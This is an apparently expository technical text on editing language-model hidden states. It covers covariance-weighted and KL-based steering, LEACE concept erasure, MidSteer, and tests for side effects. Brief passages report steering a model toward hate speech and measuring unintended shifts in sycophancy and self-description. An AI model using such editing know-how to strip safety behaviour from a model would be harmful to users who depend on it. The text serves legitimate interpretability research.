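Nearly every edit so far has kept the new hidden state close to the old one by ordinary length. When there are fewer independent probes than dimensions, infinitely many edits hit the same targets, and the choice of distance determines which one is used. Ordinary length treats a step of 1 the same in every direction. A person may care more about whether the network ever produces states like the new one, or about how much its output changes, and these concerns lead to different edits.

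### A weighted length

A d × d matrix M can put a different price on each direction. Suppose M is symmetric and positive definite, so that the weighted squared length δᵀMδ is positive for every edit except zero. If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared length. The derivation of the joint projection carries over with one change. Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2Mδ + Wᵀλ = 0 and Wδ = r, and therefore

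δ = M⁻¹Wᵀ(WM⁻¹Wᵀ)⁻¹r

The matrix WM⁻¹Wᵀ replaces the Gram matrix. Every probe in W gives its target reading whatever M is, so M affects only what those probes do not measure.

### Moving the way real states vary

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how the d numbers vary together over many inputs. Choosing M = Σ⁻¹ gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared movement along each eigenvector of Σ by the variance in that direction, as *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) explains. A step of 1 counts as only 0.5 in a direction with variance 4, but as 10 in a direction with variance 0.01. The edit becomes

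δ = ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹r

This formula inverts only the k × k covariance matrix of the readings. It works even if there are too few examples to invert Σ, provided that no reading is a linear combination of the others on those examples. The edit then stays within the directions in which the examples vary.

The covariance-based edit changes the reading of a probe u outside the set by uᵀΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹r. The factor uᵀΣWᵀ contains the covariances between u's reading and the edited readings, so this is exactly the change that a linear regression on the edited readings predicts. The Euclidean edit uses inner products instead of covariances, so raising A by 2 raises B by 1.2 regardless of the data. If B's reading rises by only 0.3 for each unit of A in the data, the covariance-based edit raises B by 0.6, with no need to set a target for B.

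The joint edit in the running example can be extended to a hidden state with three numbers, where w_A = (1, 0, 0) and w_B = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The requested changes are again 2 and −1. Suppose all three numbers have variance 1, the first and third have a correlation of 0.8, and the second is uncorrelated with both. The two targets fix the first two numbers of the edit at 2 and −2.75. The Euclidean edit does not change the third number. The covariance-based edit raises it by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because states with a higher first number usually have a higher third number.

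Whether that extra movement is welcome depends on where the correlation comes from. In the network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on images where red and triangle always occurred together, a covariance-based edit towards red would also move the state towards triangle. The edit also measures distance from the original state, so a state that was unusual before the edit can remain unusual. Measuring distance from the average state μ instead gives the new state

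μ + ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹(t − b − Wμ)

This does not depend on h, so every X-ray with the same targets would get the same hidden state, and the edit would erase everything else the network had computed about the patient.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance only to set the strength of a steering vector, leaving its direction unchanged. For each token, the method takes the largest step that keeps the state inside a region within a set distance of the states that show the desired behaviour. If the line along the steering vector misses that region, the method stops at the point on the line closest to it.

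### Erasing a concept from every linear probe

The same formula appears in work on removing a concept from a whole collection of hidden states. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept if and only if the average state is the same with and without it. This is equivalent to the states having zero covariance with the labels. The method finds the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that achieves this while changing the states least on average. The map rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the labels, and undoes the rescaling.

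For a single concept whose probe w comes from least-squares regression, the result is

h − Σw (w·(h − μ)) / (wᵀΣw)

This is the covariance-based edit with the average reading as its target.

A small example, similar to one in *LEACE*, shows how this differs from a Euclidean edit. Let the hidden state be (n, n + z), where z is a label of +1 or −1 and n is independent noise with variance 1. The best probe subtracts the first number from the second, which gives exactly z.

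| Edit | New state | Mean squared change | Can a new linear probe find z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the probe direction | (n + z/2, n + z/2) | 0.5 | yes |
| Projection along the difference of means | (n, 0) | 2 | no |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 | no |

The edit along the probe is the shortest and brings the probe's output to 0, but each number then contains half of the label. Removing the difference of means hides the label completely, but it also destroys some of the noise, which could be useful information in a real network.

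Among maps that remove the covariance over a whole dataset, the LEACE map has the smallest mean squared change for every M at once. This guarantee doesn't cover correcting a single state, so the choice of M still matters there. Someone who only needs one probe to read 0 can use the shorter first edit.

The gap between the last two rows also matters in language models. The LEACE paper reports that erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal projection that ignores correlations raised it to 3.24, and it did more damage than LEACE in all seven models tested. An experimenter who used only the orthogonal projection would have overestimated how much the models depend on part-of-speech information.

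The guarantee has limits even for linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that some linear scores can still be informative under AUROC, which compares pairs of examples, even when the averages are equal. It also distinguishes this dataset-wide guarantee from one that must hold separately within each class of the task, and neither implies the other.

### Switching one concept for another

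Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, extend the method from erasing a concept to replacing it. After their edit, the states must have the covariance with the source label, such as "horse", that they previously had with the target label, such as "motorcycle". Let s₁ and s₂ be the covariances of the hidden state with the two labels, and w₁ the least-squares probe for the source. For one pair, their solution amounts to

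h + (s₂ − s₁) (w₁·(h − μ)) / (w₁·s₁)

If s₂ is zero, this is LEACE. Ordinary steering that removes a concept by projection is the special case where the states have mean zero and Σ is the identity.

The experiment compared three methods on the image generator SDXL. Plain steering reflects the state, replacing the concept's component with its opposite. LEACE-Switch makes the same reversal using the covariance matrix, and MidSteer uses the one-way formula above. Another model scored how well the images matched the word "motorcycle". FID measures how much a set of images differs from the unsteered ones.

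| Method | Match with "motorcycle", horse prompts | Match with "motorcycle", motorcycle prompts | FID, cow prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| Plain steering | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 |

Most of the improvement on cows comes from using the covariance matrix. The one-way formula stops the edit from turning motorcycles into horses. Pictures of dogs and pigs also changed less with the covariance matrix, but pictures of legislators changed slightly more (FID 27.2 for MidSteer and 24.6 for plain steering).

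On Llama-2-7B-chat, switching toxicity to helpfulness lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the helpfulness score at 0.117. The edit was five times as strong as the one that meets the formula's covariance condition, so the theorem does not cover this result. The theorem allows several source concepts, each with its own replacement, as long as the source covariances are linearly independent, but Gaintseva and colleagues tested only one pair at a time.

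### The opposite weighting

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) presents COAST, which penalises movement most in the directions where the covariance-based edit penalises it least. The paper defines collateral damage as the average squared change along all the other feature directions in the model. Nobody can list these directions, so COAST approximates them with the second moment of the hidden states, the average of hhᵀ. This second moment equals Σ if the average state is zero, in which case the method corresponds to M = Σ instead of Σ⁻¹. The reasoning is that directions in which states are often large carry features that the model uses heavily, so an edit should disturb those least.

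In the three-number example, the two choices move the third number in opposite directions.

| M | Edit | Ordinary length | Length with M = Σ⁻¹ | Length with M = Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (2, −2.75, 0) | 3.40 | 4.32 | 3.40 |
| Σ⁻¹ | (2, −2.75, 1.6) | 3.76 | 3.40 | 4.39 |
| Σ | (2, −2.75, −1.6) | 3.76 | 6.33 | 3.00 |

With M = Σ, the edit lowers the third number to offset the change in features that combine the first and third numbers. Of the three results, this one is the least typical by Mahalanobis distance.

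COAST handles one steering direction. It keeps the length of the hidden state fixed and sets its cosine with the steering direction to a chosen value, which requires an iterative search. When M is the identity, the solution is a plain rotation towards the steering direction, so comparing the two tests the effect of the weighting directly. Across four language models, the weighting changed the average success of steering by between −0.7 and +2.1 percentage points and accuracy on general tasks by at most 0.33 points. COAST kept accuracy much higher than adding a vector did, but plain rotation had most of the same advantage, so the advantage probably comes from keeping the length fixed.

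Nguyen and colleagues also found correlations below −0.9 between their damage measure and accuracy on six benchmarks. Stronger steering raises almost any measure of distance while lowering accuracy, so these correlations do not show that M = Σ is the better choice.

### Changing the output as little as possible

Neither covariance weighting takes account of what the network does with the hidden state. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure distance by the output instead. They study the last hidden state of a language model, which the *softmax* function turns directly into token probabilities. If γ_y is the output vector of token y, its probability is proportional to e^(h·γ_y). Their distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old probabilities P to the new ones P′:

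KL = the sum of P(y) ln( P(y) / P′(y) ) over all tokens

It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Let φ(h) be the average output vector, weighted by the token probabilities. It is also the gradient of A(h), the logarithm of the sum of e^(h·γ_y) over all tokens. In terms of the old and new states, the divergence is

A(h′) − A(h) − φ(h)·(h′ − h)

Its gradient with respect to h′ is φ(h′) − φ(h). At the closest state that gives a probe w its target reading, this gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that leaves the reading unchanged. It is therefore a multiple of w:

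φ(h′) = φ(h) + a w

The edit adds the probe direction to the average output vector instead of the hidden state. Park and colleagues call this *dual steering*.

Their theorem treats one concept, but the first part extends to several. Put the probes in the rows of W and require Wh′ + b = t. The gradient must now be perpendicular to every direction that leaves all k readings unchanged, so it is a weighted sum of the probe directions:

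φ(h′) = φ(h) + Wᵀa

The k targets determine the k coefficients in a. Because A is convex, any state that satisfies this condition and meets the targets minimises the divergence. For small edits, φ(h′) − φ(h) is approximately Hδ, where H is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the current token probabilities. If H is invertible, the extension then reduces to the weighted formula with M = H. Park and colleagues neither state nor test this version for several concepts.

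### Father, mother and friend

They illustrate the aim with the prompt "He is my", which a model might continue with "father" or "friend". An edit from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. In an invented example, the output vectors are (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0.5, 1) for "friend", and the probe lies along (1, 0). The edit should make "father" and "mother" equally likely.

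| | Edit | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Euclidean | (2.20, 0) | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| Dual steering | (2.20, −0.51) | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Both edits produce the same probe reading. The Euclidean edit also makes "friend" more likely, because the output vector for "friend" points partly along the probe direction. Dual steering moves the average output vector from (0.18, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2), exactly along the probe direction.

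By the second part of the theorem, dual steering changes the off-target probabilities as little as possible under two strong assumptions. First, the female share must be the same within every word pair, such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt". Second, the probe's reading must determine this share exactly for every hidden state. With several concepts, the readings would have to determine the joint probabilities of all the concepts.

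The second assumption failed in the experiments. At the same probe reading, states from dual steering typically gave the target concept a lower probability than states from real text did, so steering to a target reading did not reliably produce the corresponding probability.

### Dual steering in practice

The average output vector always lies within the region that the individual output vectors enclose, so a long step along the probe can ask for a value that no hidden state produces. If the model is nearly certain of a few tokens, H is also close to singular. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps, each in the direction v that solves

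(H + αI)v = w

They recompute H after every step and set α to 0.005. When the current probabilities allow no movement along the probe, the added term first spreads probability over more tokens. On the language model, they computed H from only the 20,000 most likely of about 262,000 tokens, which changed H very little. For several probes, one could solve this equation once per probe and combine the solutions so that each step makes the same fraction of every requested change.

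The tests used Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. On Gemma, the concepts were three changes of verb form and a switch from English to French. Both Euclidean and dual steering raised the target concept's probability close to 1, but dual steering generally preserved the other probabilities better during the change. For a sentence ending in "to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while Euclidean steering moved much of it to unrelated words such as "to". As Euclidean steering changed a caption from cat to dog, a picture of both animals temporarily ranked first.

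Euclidean steering did well in some cases, typically when the total probability of the word pairs stayed nearly constant. This often happened with probes computed as differences between mean hidden states.

### From the last layer to the middle ones

The theorem applies only to a hidden state that feeds the softmax directly. An edit in a middle layer passes through more layers before reaching the softmax, so the relation between h and φ no longer holds there. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) approximates the distance at the middle layer. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the last hidden state with respect to the middle one, the divergence for a small edit δ is about half of δᵀJᵀHJδ, so M = JᵀHJ. This approximation holds only near the current state, so the method takes repeated small steps.

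They tested three changes of verb form, one at a time, and compared edits that reached the same concept probability. Using the identity instead of JᵀHJ increased the typical unintended change in other tokens' probabilities by a factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 on Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through these models, the advantage of JᵀHJ was no longer significant.

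The matrix H can also serve as a penalty when there are no target readings. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for edits to the last hidden state that raise a reward, and penalise δᵀHδ instead of squared length. This penalty is the variance of the changes in the tokens' logits, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. An edit that raises every logit by the same amount has no penalty, whatever its length, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also caution that the approximation can be too high or too low for large edits.

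### What each distance protects

Minimising Euclidean distance makes the smallest change to the hidden state in ordinary length. It needs no data beyond the probes, but it depends on the units of the hidden state. Multiplying one of the d coordinates by ten, and adjusting the next layer and the probes to match, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged but alter the effect of the Euclidean edit. The covariance-based edit and dual steering (without its added αI) would have the same effect in either set of units.

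The covariance-based edit keeps the state typical only as far as averages and correlations describe what is typical. If real states form separate clusters, say for birds and fish, a state halfway between them can look typical by this measure even though no input produces it. The edit suits someone who is correcting a mistake and wants related predictions to change too. For a doctor who has confirmed the other eleven findings, it is safer to protect those readings explicitly, which is possible with any M.

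Distances based on outputs protect behaviour most directly, so they can defeat a correction that is meant to change the output. The doctor's classifier has one output, the probability of any finding, which depends on a single weighted sum of the last hidden state. Unless that sum is a combination of the edited readings, some edit meets every target and leaves the output unchanged. The KL distance would choose such an edit, so correcting "no edema" to "edema" would never change the prediction. In Park and colleagues' tests, the concept was part of the output, so changing the reading had to change the token probabilities.

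## Whether matching the probe readings changes the model's behaviour

Two edits can give the same probe reading but lead to different outputs, as in the example of "father", "mother" and "friend". A joint edit therefore has to pass three tests. The probes that guided it should give their target readings, an independently trained probe should give matching readings, and the network's output should change as intended. For linear probes, the algebra guarantees only that the edit passes the first test.

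### Perfect readings and modest changes in text

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the probe readings always reached their extreme targets, but the text changed much less. In a separate test, models responded to 100 neutral prompts about films, three times each. A language model that was not told which method had produced each response rated how strongly it expressed the requested sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.74 without steering and 2.88 with it. Steering with directions from an older method, with edit strengths set by the same rule, averaged 2.14.

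These averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every version of the text was valid. Unsteered text already scored 5.61 for overall steering success, so the rise to 6.05 with steering is hard to interpret. Individual outputs can miss the target completely. When Gao and colleagues steered towards hate speech, one output was "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

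Higher probe confidence does not predict a larger steering effect. For medical questions that language models answered wrongly, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question.

### Two accurate probes can be nearly perpendicular

Many directions can detect the same concept, so Canby and colleagues had good reason to judge edits with separately trained probes. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Gemma 2-2B questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Two directions, one from mean hidden states and one from the output vectors of chosen words, each separated real from invented almost perfectly. The cosine between them was 0.11, so an edit of length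 1 along one changes the other's reading by only 0.11.

Neither direction was close to the one that makes the model refuse to answer (cosines of 0.12 and −0.06). Adding the difference of means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. In contrast, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its JSON output in code marks. Galeone and colleagues found no way to tell such cases apart using cosines alone, so the output has to be tested directly.

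### A network whose correct output is known

It is usually hard to say what a model should output after an edit. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) avoids this problem by using a small transformer trained on an artificial process. The process moves at random between three hidden conditions and emits one of three symbols at each step. To predict the next symbol well, the network has to track its *belief*, the probability of each condition given the symbols so far. Anyone who knows the process can calculate the correct belief for any sequence and the correct prediction for any belief.

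Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for the three belief coordinates and edited all three together. The beliefs add up to 1, so the three probe directions lie in a plane, like those for rock, paper and scissors. The joint edit therefore requires the pseudoinverse. They tried 496 target beliefs from each of three starting states and compared the network's prediction with the correct one.

They fitted the probes by ordinary least squares and by *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights. They compared these probes with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns directions by optimising the results of interventions. Both error columns show mean squared errors.

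| Directions | Error in reading the beliefs | Error in the output after editing | Angle to the DAS plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 0° |

The least-squares probes read the beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probes, but edits along their directions had almost no effect on the output. With ridge probes, the error after editing was about 110 times smaller than with least-squares probes and nearly matched that of DAS.

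### Why the best readers steered worst

The explanation lies in directions along which the hidden states hardly vary. Take the principal components of the hidden states, which are perpendicular axes whose coordinates are uncorrelated. Along each axis, regression on n examples gives the probe the weight

covariance with the target / (σ² + λ/n)

where σ² is the variance along that axis and λ is the ridge penalty. With λ = 0, a very small variance can turn a tiny covariance into a large weight. Even an axis unrelated to the target has some covariance with it in a finite sample, typically σ/√n for a target with variance 1. Its weight is then about 1/(σ√n), which grows as σ shrinks.

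Suppose there are 8,000 examples, and the network uses one axis and ignores another, quieter one.

| | Axis the network uses | Quiet axis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation σ | 2 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.00011 |
| Weight, λ = 0 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Weight, λ = 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.00009 |
| Edit that raises the reading by 1, λ = 0 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Edit that raises the reading by 1, λ = 10,000 | 5.25 | 0.002 |

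The quiet axis hardly affects ordinary readings, because a weight of 1.12 times a typical value of 0.01 is only 0.011. But an edit moves the state in proportion to the weights, so without the penalty most of the movement is along the quiet axis. With the penalty, the edit moves the state 28 times as far along the axis that the network uses.

This effect was extreme in the small transformer, where a single axis with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ carried 91.5 percent of the squared weight of the least-squares probes. Emneby and colleagues fitted these probes on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling error cannot explain the covariance between that axis and the probe targets. They leave the origin of this covariance open, but dividing it by a tiny variance inflates the probe weights in the same way.

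The useless edits were also shorter. In the table, the edit has length 0.87 without the penalty and 5.25 with it. The variances that Emneby and colleagues report for the transformer imply that the least-squares edits were roughly 20,000 times shorter than the ridge edits. Choosing the smallest edit makes sense for a fixed set of probes, but a small edit is not evidence that the probes are good.

### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

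Emneby and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. Earlier research had found a direction that controls such numbers in the model, so a failure would suggest a fault in the probe rather than the lack of a usable direction. They swapped two people's components along a single direction in the hidden state at layer 8 and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed from one person's to the other's.

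With the least-squares probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no swap. It fell to 7.1 with ridge regression and 6.4 with DAS. The angle to the DAS direction was 84.7 degrees for the least-squares direction and 26.3 degrees for the ridge direction. Ridge regression did not just pick the direction of greatest variance, since the hidden states varied about 6,700 times as much along the top principal component as along the ridge direction.

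Testing the probes on new examples would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same test would have missed it in the small transformer, because the least-squares probes were still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probes on unseen sequences. A second least-squares probe could therefore give similar readings to the first even if neither was useful for editing. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions, whereas Gao and colleagues choose it by accuracy.

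Only the small-transformer test used a joint edit, and that model's three beliefs have just two degrees of freedom. The swaps in Llama move the state only as far as two real people differ, so they do not show what a longer push along the least-squares direction would do. The derivation covers regression on numerical targets, while most concept probes are logistic classifiers. It also explains only why probes without a penalty can fail, but even the best ridge probe, which has a penalty, left about half of the error in the predicted decade.

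### Reading with one set of directions and writing with another

The vectors added to the hidden state do not have to be the probe directions. Let the k columns of a d × k matrix U be *writing vectors*, chosen because they change the output, and let a be the list of their coefficients. Adding Ua changes the readings by WUa, so the coefficients must satisfy

(WU)a = r

and the edit is Ua. The entry of WU in row i and column j, w_i·u_j, is the change in reading i from adding writing vector j once. With U = Wᵀ, this is the ordinary joint edit.

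Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, provide the most direct evidence for separating the two roles. They compared directions of the form

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean hidden states with and without a concept, and Σ_W is the covariance within each group. A small λ gives a classifier, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They used three language models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. To avoid rewarding a direction just for disturbing the model more, they compared all directions at the same average change in predictions on neutral sentences.

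In all six combinations, the best probe was closer to the classifier end than the best steering direction. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations when the layer varied. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe did about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56 percent better. This gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

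Their algebra also applies to the covariance-based edit, U = ΣWᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of all hidden states. Multiplying the exact classifier direction, Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), by Σ gives a multiple of μ₁ − μ₀. So if several such probes are fitted to the same states, the edit uses the classifiers to read the concepts and moves the hidden state along the differences of means.

The invented capitals showed that a difference of means can be a poor vector for editing a hidden state. Probe directions sometimes work. Pan and colleagues called their probe directions causally inert, but in their main test these steered about as well as the uncorrected contrast directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a best steering score of 0.530 on conflicting instructions, but only 0.156 with a direction that should have steered best if it only needed to separate the examples.

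Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a direction that reads well may have little effect. They measure a concept by the total probability of words associated with it, and show that a small step changes this probability by the product of three factors:

- Capacity is how strongly the step changes the model's output scores in general.
- Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are. It is low if they are almost impossible or almost certain.
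- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the output scores and the concept's words.

Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent, low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent, and low alignment could reverse it. Capacity is the length of the step under the output-based distance that *FishBack* uses, so an edit that minimises this distance favours directions with low capacity.

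Shafran and Geva then restricted their probes to the 128 directions with the most capacity. The median steering score rose by 17 percent on Llama and 118 percent on Gemma, with the other two models in between, while typical detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. No fixed set of writing vectors will suit every input, since for most models the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. These studies also steered with one direction at a time, so they do not show how well the combined formula works for joint edits.

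### When the writing vectors cannot separate the readings

The formula fails if WU is singular, meaning that some nonzero combination of the writing vectors leaves every reading unchanged. This can happen even if the probe directions are linearly independent and the writing vectors are too. If WU is nearly singular, a solution exists but may require a very large edit.

With one concept, the edit has length |r| / |w·u|, where r is the requested change in the reading and w·u is the cosine between the unit probe direction and the unit writing vector. Changing the reading by 1 requires an edit of length 8.3 if the cosine is 0.12, and of length 100 if it is 0.01. With two concepts, the edit can be long even if each writing vector has a reasonable effect on its own probe. For example, two probes A and B in three dimensions might have directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), with requested changes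 of 2 and −1.

| Writing vectors | Coefficients | Edit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe directions | 4.06, −3.44 | (2, −2.75, 0) | 3.40 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.33, −4.58 | (2, −2.75, −1) | 3.54 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.1, −0.79) | 30.8, −27.5 | (2, −2.75, 46.5) | 46.6 |

All three edits reach both targets. In the last row, the two writing vectors have almost the same effect on the readings, so separating A from B takes large coefficients with opposite signs. These coefficients move the hidden state by 46.5 along the third coordinate, but the readings don't show this because neither probe has any weight there.

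The smallest singular value of WU is the smallest change in the readings that a combination of writing vectors can produce when its coefficient vector has length 1. It can be checked before any edit, and a small value means that some changes to the readings would need large coefficients. Penalizing the length of the edit, Ua, limits the damage but leaves some error in the readings. Protected concepts need writing vectors too. If the doctor wants to set all thirteen readings with only two writing vectors, there are thirteen equations in two unknowns and usually no solution.

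### Large edits and unusual hidden states

Joint edits are longest when they move the readings of two concepts in opposite directions even though the concepts' probe directions overlap. Suppose an edit raises one reading and lowers another by the same amount. If the edit is 15 percent as long as the hidden state when the two probe directions are orthogonal, it is 47 percent as long when their cosine is 0.9. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the damage from large edits by separating a hidden state's direction from its length.

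Aparin and Gaintseva used seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes worked almost equally well after every hidden state was scaled to length 1, and probes given only the length performed near chance, so the concepts were encoded mainly in the state's direction. The researchers then rotated each state until its cosine with a steering vector reached a chosen value, either keeping the state's length or increasing it by 20 percent. The last two columns show perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unsteered model's (higher is worse).

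| Cosine after steering | Gain on the task, length kept | Perplexity, length kept | Perplexity, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 points | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 points | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 points | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 points | 152 | 83.5 |

Raising the state's cosine with the steering vector from 0.3 to 0.5 improved the task score by less than one point but made perplexity almost five times as high. If the state starts perpendicular to the steering vector, reaching a cosine of 0.3 by addition takes an edit 31 percent as long as the state, and reaching 0.5 takes one 58 percent as long. At high strengths, adding vectors without restoring the state's length usually did less damage than rotating the state to the same angle and keeping its length. Plain addition can still do severe damage, as it did in Deng's GEMS tests.

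Aparin and Gaintseva also kept the cosine and the length fixed and rotated only the rest of the hidden state by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The reading along the steering vector did not change, but perplexity rose by about a further 22 percent. When they rotated the state towards directions in which real states vary most, perplexity rose by 32 to 43 percent. Neither a correct reading nor a normal length ensures that the later layers can still use the state. Aparin and Gaintseva tested only one layer per model and one concept at a time, so their figures are not safe limits for editing several concepts at once.

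### Side effects on other behaviours

An edit can also change behaviours that no probe in the set measures. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *SteeringControl*, using 17 datasets, five steering methods and two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered one behaviour at a time, towards more harmful answers, fewer invented facts or less bias, and measured all the others. They define *effectiveness* as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so a rise from 60 to 80 percent counts as 50 percent. *Entanglement* is the change in the behaviours they did not steer.

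Researchers often check for side effects of steering with questions about common misconceptions or with reasoning problems. Siu and colleagues found relatively small changes on these tests. They found larger changes in sycophancy, in whether the model described itself as human-like, and, when they steered one of their three target behaviours, in the other two. The most effective steering method also had the most side effects. Steering only when the prompt resembled the target behaviour often reduced the side effects considerably and was nearly as effective.

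Protecting a few readings in a joint edit therefore does not rule out side effects. Siu and colleagues did not steer several behaviours together, and they cut generated answers off after 64 tokens, so their scores would not reflect any later effects.

### Testing a joint edit

A test of a joint edit should use inputs that played no part in fitting the probes or choosing the edit's strength. Five measurements cover the ways in which the edits above failed:

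1. *Target error.* Read the guiding probes again after the edit and compare each reading with its target. For an exact edit, any error beyond rounding indicates a mistake in the calculation. For a penalised edit, the error shows how much of the request it left unmet.

2. *Drift of protected readings.* Record the largest change in any protected reading, since an average can hide one bad case. For the doctor, this means checking all eleven other findings, and whether any of them crossed zero.

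3. *Fresh probes.* Train new probes on different examples and with a different method, because two least-squares probes can share the same fault. Check both the corrected and the protected concepts. Probes at a later layer also show whether the change survives further computation.

4. *Output effect.* Compare the output with the correct answer where one is known. Apply each correction alone as well as together, since two edits that no longer interfere in the readings can still interfere in the output. The original chest X-ray classifiers would fail at this point. For language models, the test should also cover fluency, general ability and behaviours that the edit was not meant to change.

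5. *A random edit of equal length.* Repeat the output test with many random directions, each scaled to the length of the joint edit. Galeone and colleagues used 100.

The random edits are necessary because any large edit can change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), edits in a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where edits were at most a quarter of the hidden state's typical length, the change was only 0.8 points and was not statistically significant.

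Comparing the joint edit with random edits of the same length can still be too easy a test. Shafran and Geva found that differences of means had 90 percent more capacity than random directions of the same length, so a random edit usually disturbs the output less. A second set of random edits can be scaled until they change predictions on neutral inputs as much as the joint edit does. Comparing the joint edit with this set shows whether it has the intended effect or just changes the output a lot.
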